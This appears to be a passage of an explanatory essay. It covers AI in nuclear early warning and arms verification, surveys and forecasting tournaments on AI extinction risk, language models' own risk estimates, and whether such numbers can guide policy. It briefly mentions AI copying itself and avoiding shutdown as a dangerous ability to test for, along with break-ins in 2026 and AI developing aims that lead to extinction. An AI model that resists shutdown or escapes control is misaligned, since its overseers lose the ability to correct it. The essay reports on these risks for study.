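AI could also prevent wars that would otherwise start by mistake. In 1979 NORAD's duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about possible missile launches. If a warning system wrongly reported an attack in one of every 1,000 such conferences, it would raise a false alarm about every eight months. An AI that cut the error rate to one in 10,000 would raise one about every six and a half years.

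AI's speed could also help if it gave leaders more time to think. If an AI could do in one minute the kind of check that took officers almost six minutes in November 1979, leaders would have about five more minutes. But a government could instead use that time to launch sooner, and officers who almost never see a false alarm may be slower to doubt the next one.

The LessWrong critic of Payne's study suggests limiting AI to calming a crisis, by letting it only advise against or veto an escalation that humans had ordered. A government would probably reject a veto, for fear that an enemy could hack the system and leave the country defenceless. An adviser whose only job is to look for reasons to wait is more realistic. Today's models would not necessarily be good at this, since the models in Payne's study never made a concession. Nor do they reliably favour arms control. In tests by Jensen and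 colleagues, models recommended cooperating with an arms control agreement in 28% to 59% of their answers, depending on the model.

Verification may be the more promising use. Countries are more willing to limit their weapons when they can check that others are doing the same, and AI can search far more satellite images than human analysts can. It might also help inspectors confirm what a data centre is doing without revealing a company's secrets, which would partly answer the objection that rivals can't see each other's progress.

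AI that helps inspectors find weapons also makes those weapons easier to destroy. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its missiles would survive an attack, usually because they are hidden in submarines or on moving trucks. If AI could track these submarines and trucks, a government might fear losing all its missiles at once and decide to launch early in a crisis. Inspectors could avoid much of this danger by counting missiles without publishing where they are, but neither side could be sure that the other was using its AI only to count.

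## What are estimates of the risk worth?

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are useful for showing what informed people believe, but they don't measure the danger well. AI researchers typically answer 5% or 10%, skilled general forecasters have given less than 1%, and individual experts' answers range from almost zero to 99%. Rewording the question can change the answer, and nobody has shown that one group's estimates are more accurate than another's. There are far fewer estimates of the risk of a war caused by AI.

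### What did 2,778 AI researchers say?

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of the 2,778 who took part. Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

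| Cause named in the question | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row can't be right if the first one is. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers seem to have made the same mistake as the Americans who worried more about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending at all.

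Wording mattered even more for dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the survey's questions also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. Katja Grace, who led the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

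Only 15% of the people invited took part, so critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Grace reasonably replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that the median estimate was still 5% among people who had given the subject little or no thought. She is less confident about the forecasts themselves, and describes experts' predictions as often inconsistent and unreliable.

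### The forecasting tournament of 2022

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters are generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought 169 superforecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. In the journal version of their survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give uncertainty ranges of 0.49% to 10% for the specialists' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. The real gap between the two groups could therefore be much smaller or larger than the roughly eightfold difference between these medians.

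Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months to discuss their reasons and incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm their existing beliefs. No one will soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

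The same explanation could apply to the sceptics. They didn't move either, and they are just as safe from embarrassment.

### Why do the two sides disagree?

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again with 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, not to anything the sceptics had said.

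Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both groups also expected powerful AI, and gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop aims that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

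The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants put the chance of a severe outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. That question also covered milder disasters, such as a halving of the population, so the longer period only partly explains why the forecasts were closer.

The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer. One of the best they found was METR or a similar organisation discovering that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. But the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The break-ins of 2026 were a modest demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

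These medians don't represent any wider population, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. They found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

Some experts may disagree because they have not heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. People new to the subject are easier to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard about Soares's book. The median estimate rose from around 50% to around 70%. Among those who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, but none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

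The audience had chosen to attend, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Still, an estimate that rises by 20 points in an hour is not a settled judgement. The tournament's participants had the opposite problem, because they hardly changed their estimates after months of argument.

### What do the newest panels say?

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. Panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

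The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert also attributes roughly 30% of all risk of a catastrophe this large to AI in the first scenario, and about two-thirds in the second.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022 and 2023. A disaster that killed 10% of people would leave more than seven billion alive, so extinction must be less likely than such a disaster, perhaps far less likely. In March 2026, the average estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, of which AI contributed about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

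Another panel gave more alarming numbers because it was asked about smaller disasters. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts could see each other's reasons and revise their answers over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities. But the study defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Americans reported almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would reach the financial threshold without any deaths.

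### Are there estimates for a war?

None of these surveys gives a probability that AI will cause a war. The closest figures in the study by Saeri and colleagues are for weapons and cyberattacks, which stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards, and for competition between companies or states, at 16.6%. The weapons category includes malware and engineered diseases as well as autonomous weapons, and the competition category is about rivals rushing out unsafe systems, so either kind of catastrophe could happen in peacetime.

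The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%. Military systems were among the causes they expected most often, behind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. But a single air strike can kill 50 people, so these forecasts are weak evidence about the risk of war.

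In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and computing, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey used nuclear war only as a comparison for the scale of the catastrophe, as the Center for AI Safety's statement does.

Any precise figure for the risk of an AI-caused war is mostly a guess. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI caused one in ten such wars, the risk would be 0.4%, and if it caused one in a hundred, 0.04%, but nobody has good evidence for either share. Christiano's 9% covers terrorism and other causes as well as war, and Burdette and Demelash called the probability of a preventive attack low without saying how low.

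### Is the language models' 10% evidence or an echo?

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the first of the researchers' three questions. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

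These answers look more like an echo of what people have written, since developers train models on that writing, including the surveys described above. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. The narrow range is also what we would expect if the models were repeating a typical view. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and warns that they may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people. Counting them as 241 separate votes would overstate how much evidence they provide.

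Two results are harder to explain as simple repetition. Estimates rose from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best guesses but raised the upper end of their uncertainty ranges.

Kauk raises the possibility that models are beginning to understand their own abilities. Even if they are, the risk also depends on the aims of future systems and on how governments respond, and models have no better information about those than people do. A more capable model might also have absorbed more of the pessimistic literature, or be better at reproducing it.

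Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to test whether it still outputs 10%. That would be difficult, because people discuss these numbers all over the internet. It may also get harder, since future training data could include reports that earlier models output 10%.

### Does a poor record on AI progress count against a forecaster?

It's too early to tell how well forecasters judged the risk of extinction by 2100, but their forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, including four about AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

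| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given these four results a 9.7% chance, and the specialists 24.6%.

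Experts have also greatly underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, was proved with AI a year later, in November 2026.

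These misses matter because forecasters think faster progress is more dangerous. The expert panel put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those were the only possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 2.8%. If events persuade them that rapid progress is 90% likely, their estimate should rise to 9.2%, more than three times as high, even if their views about alignment haven't changed. People who gave low estimates because they expected slow progress should raise them.

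But this doesn't show that the most worried forecasters are right. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, though, and many of the others were about subjects such as renewable energy, where forecasters had expected *too much* progress.

People who expect very fast progress will look like good forecasters whenever progress is fast, whether or not they understand the dangers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the group saw more than a 10% chance of advanced AI leading to an extremely bad outcome. Their success is a reason to listen to them about benchmarks, but benchmark scores are not evidence about what an AI will want or how governments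 will react. People who predict technical progress well can still be wrong about its social effects. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but overestimated public attention to AI.

A forecaster's poor record of predicting how fast AI will progress should count against their estimate of extinction risk to the extent that the estimate depends on that pace. It should count much less against sceptics who think extinction is unlikely because people are hard to kill.

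### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but there are no records of similar species that built a superintelligence. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of AI development. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which people normally improve by finding out when they were wrong.

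Extinction forecasts provide almost no such feedback. Suppose someone trusts the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally. If humanity then survives AI until 2100, that person should trust the superforecasters only slightly more, 50.7% to 49.3%, because both groups thought survival very likely. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be alive to compare the forecasts. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" on this subject, citing slow feedback and the difficulty of finding short-term events that stand in for long-term ones.

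The most damaging evidence against these estimates is how much they depend on wording. When researchers gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked for odds instead of percentages, the graduates' estimates of extinction from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Grace replies that researchers have found so large an effect only once, and that AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. This gives some reason to trust the experts' estimates, but very little reason to trust the public's.

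Grace's more important reply is that decisions about AI are already bets on the future. A government that lets companies proceed is assuming that the risk is tolerable, even if it never states an estimate. Asking thousands of researchers at least makes that assumption explicit. Their answers also disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

Some decisions don't require precise estimates. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, and its downsides are as bad as 100,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.0125%. The specialists and the superforecasters both put the risk higher than that, so both should support it. Some of the sceptics in the follow-up study reasoned similarly, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

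Now suppose the measure is a long pause that does as much harm as 10 million deaths, because it delays new medicines. The threshold rises to 1.25%. The pause is justified at the specialists' estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. The decision would depend on the estimates, which aren't reliable enough to settle it. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead examines how much risk a well-meaning planner should accept in return for faster growth. That makes the trade-off clearer, but someone still has to judge whether the real risk exceeds that limit.

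Calculations like these also need an estimate of how much a policy would help, which I've simply assumed to be a tenth.
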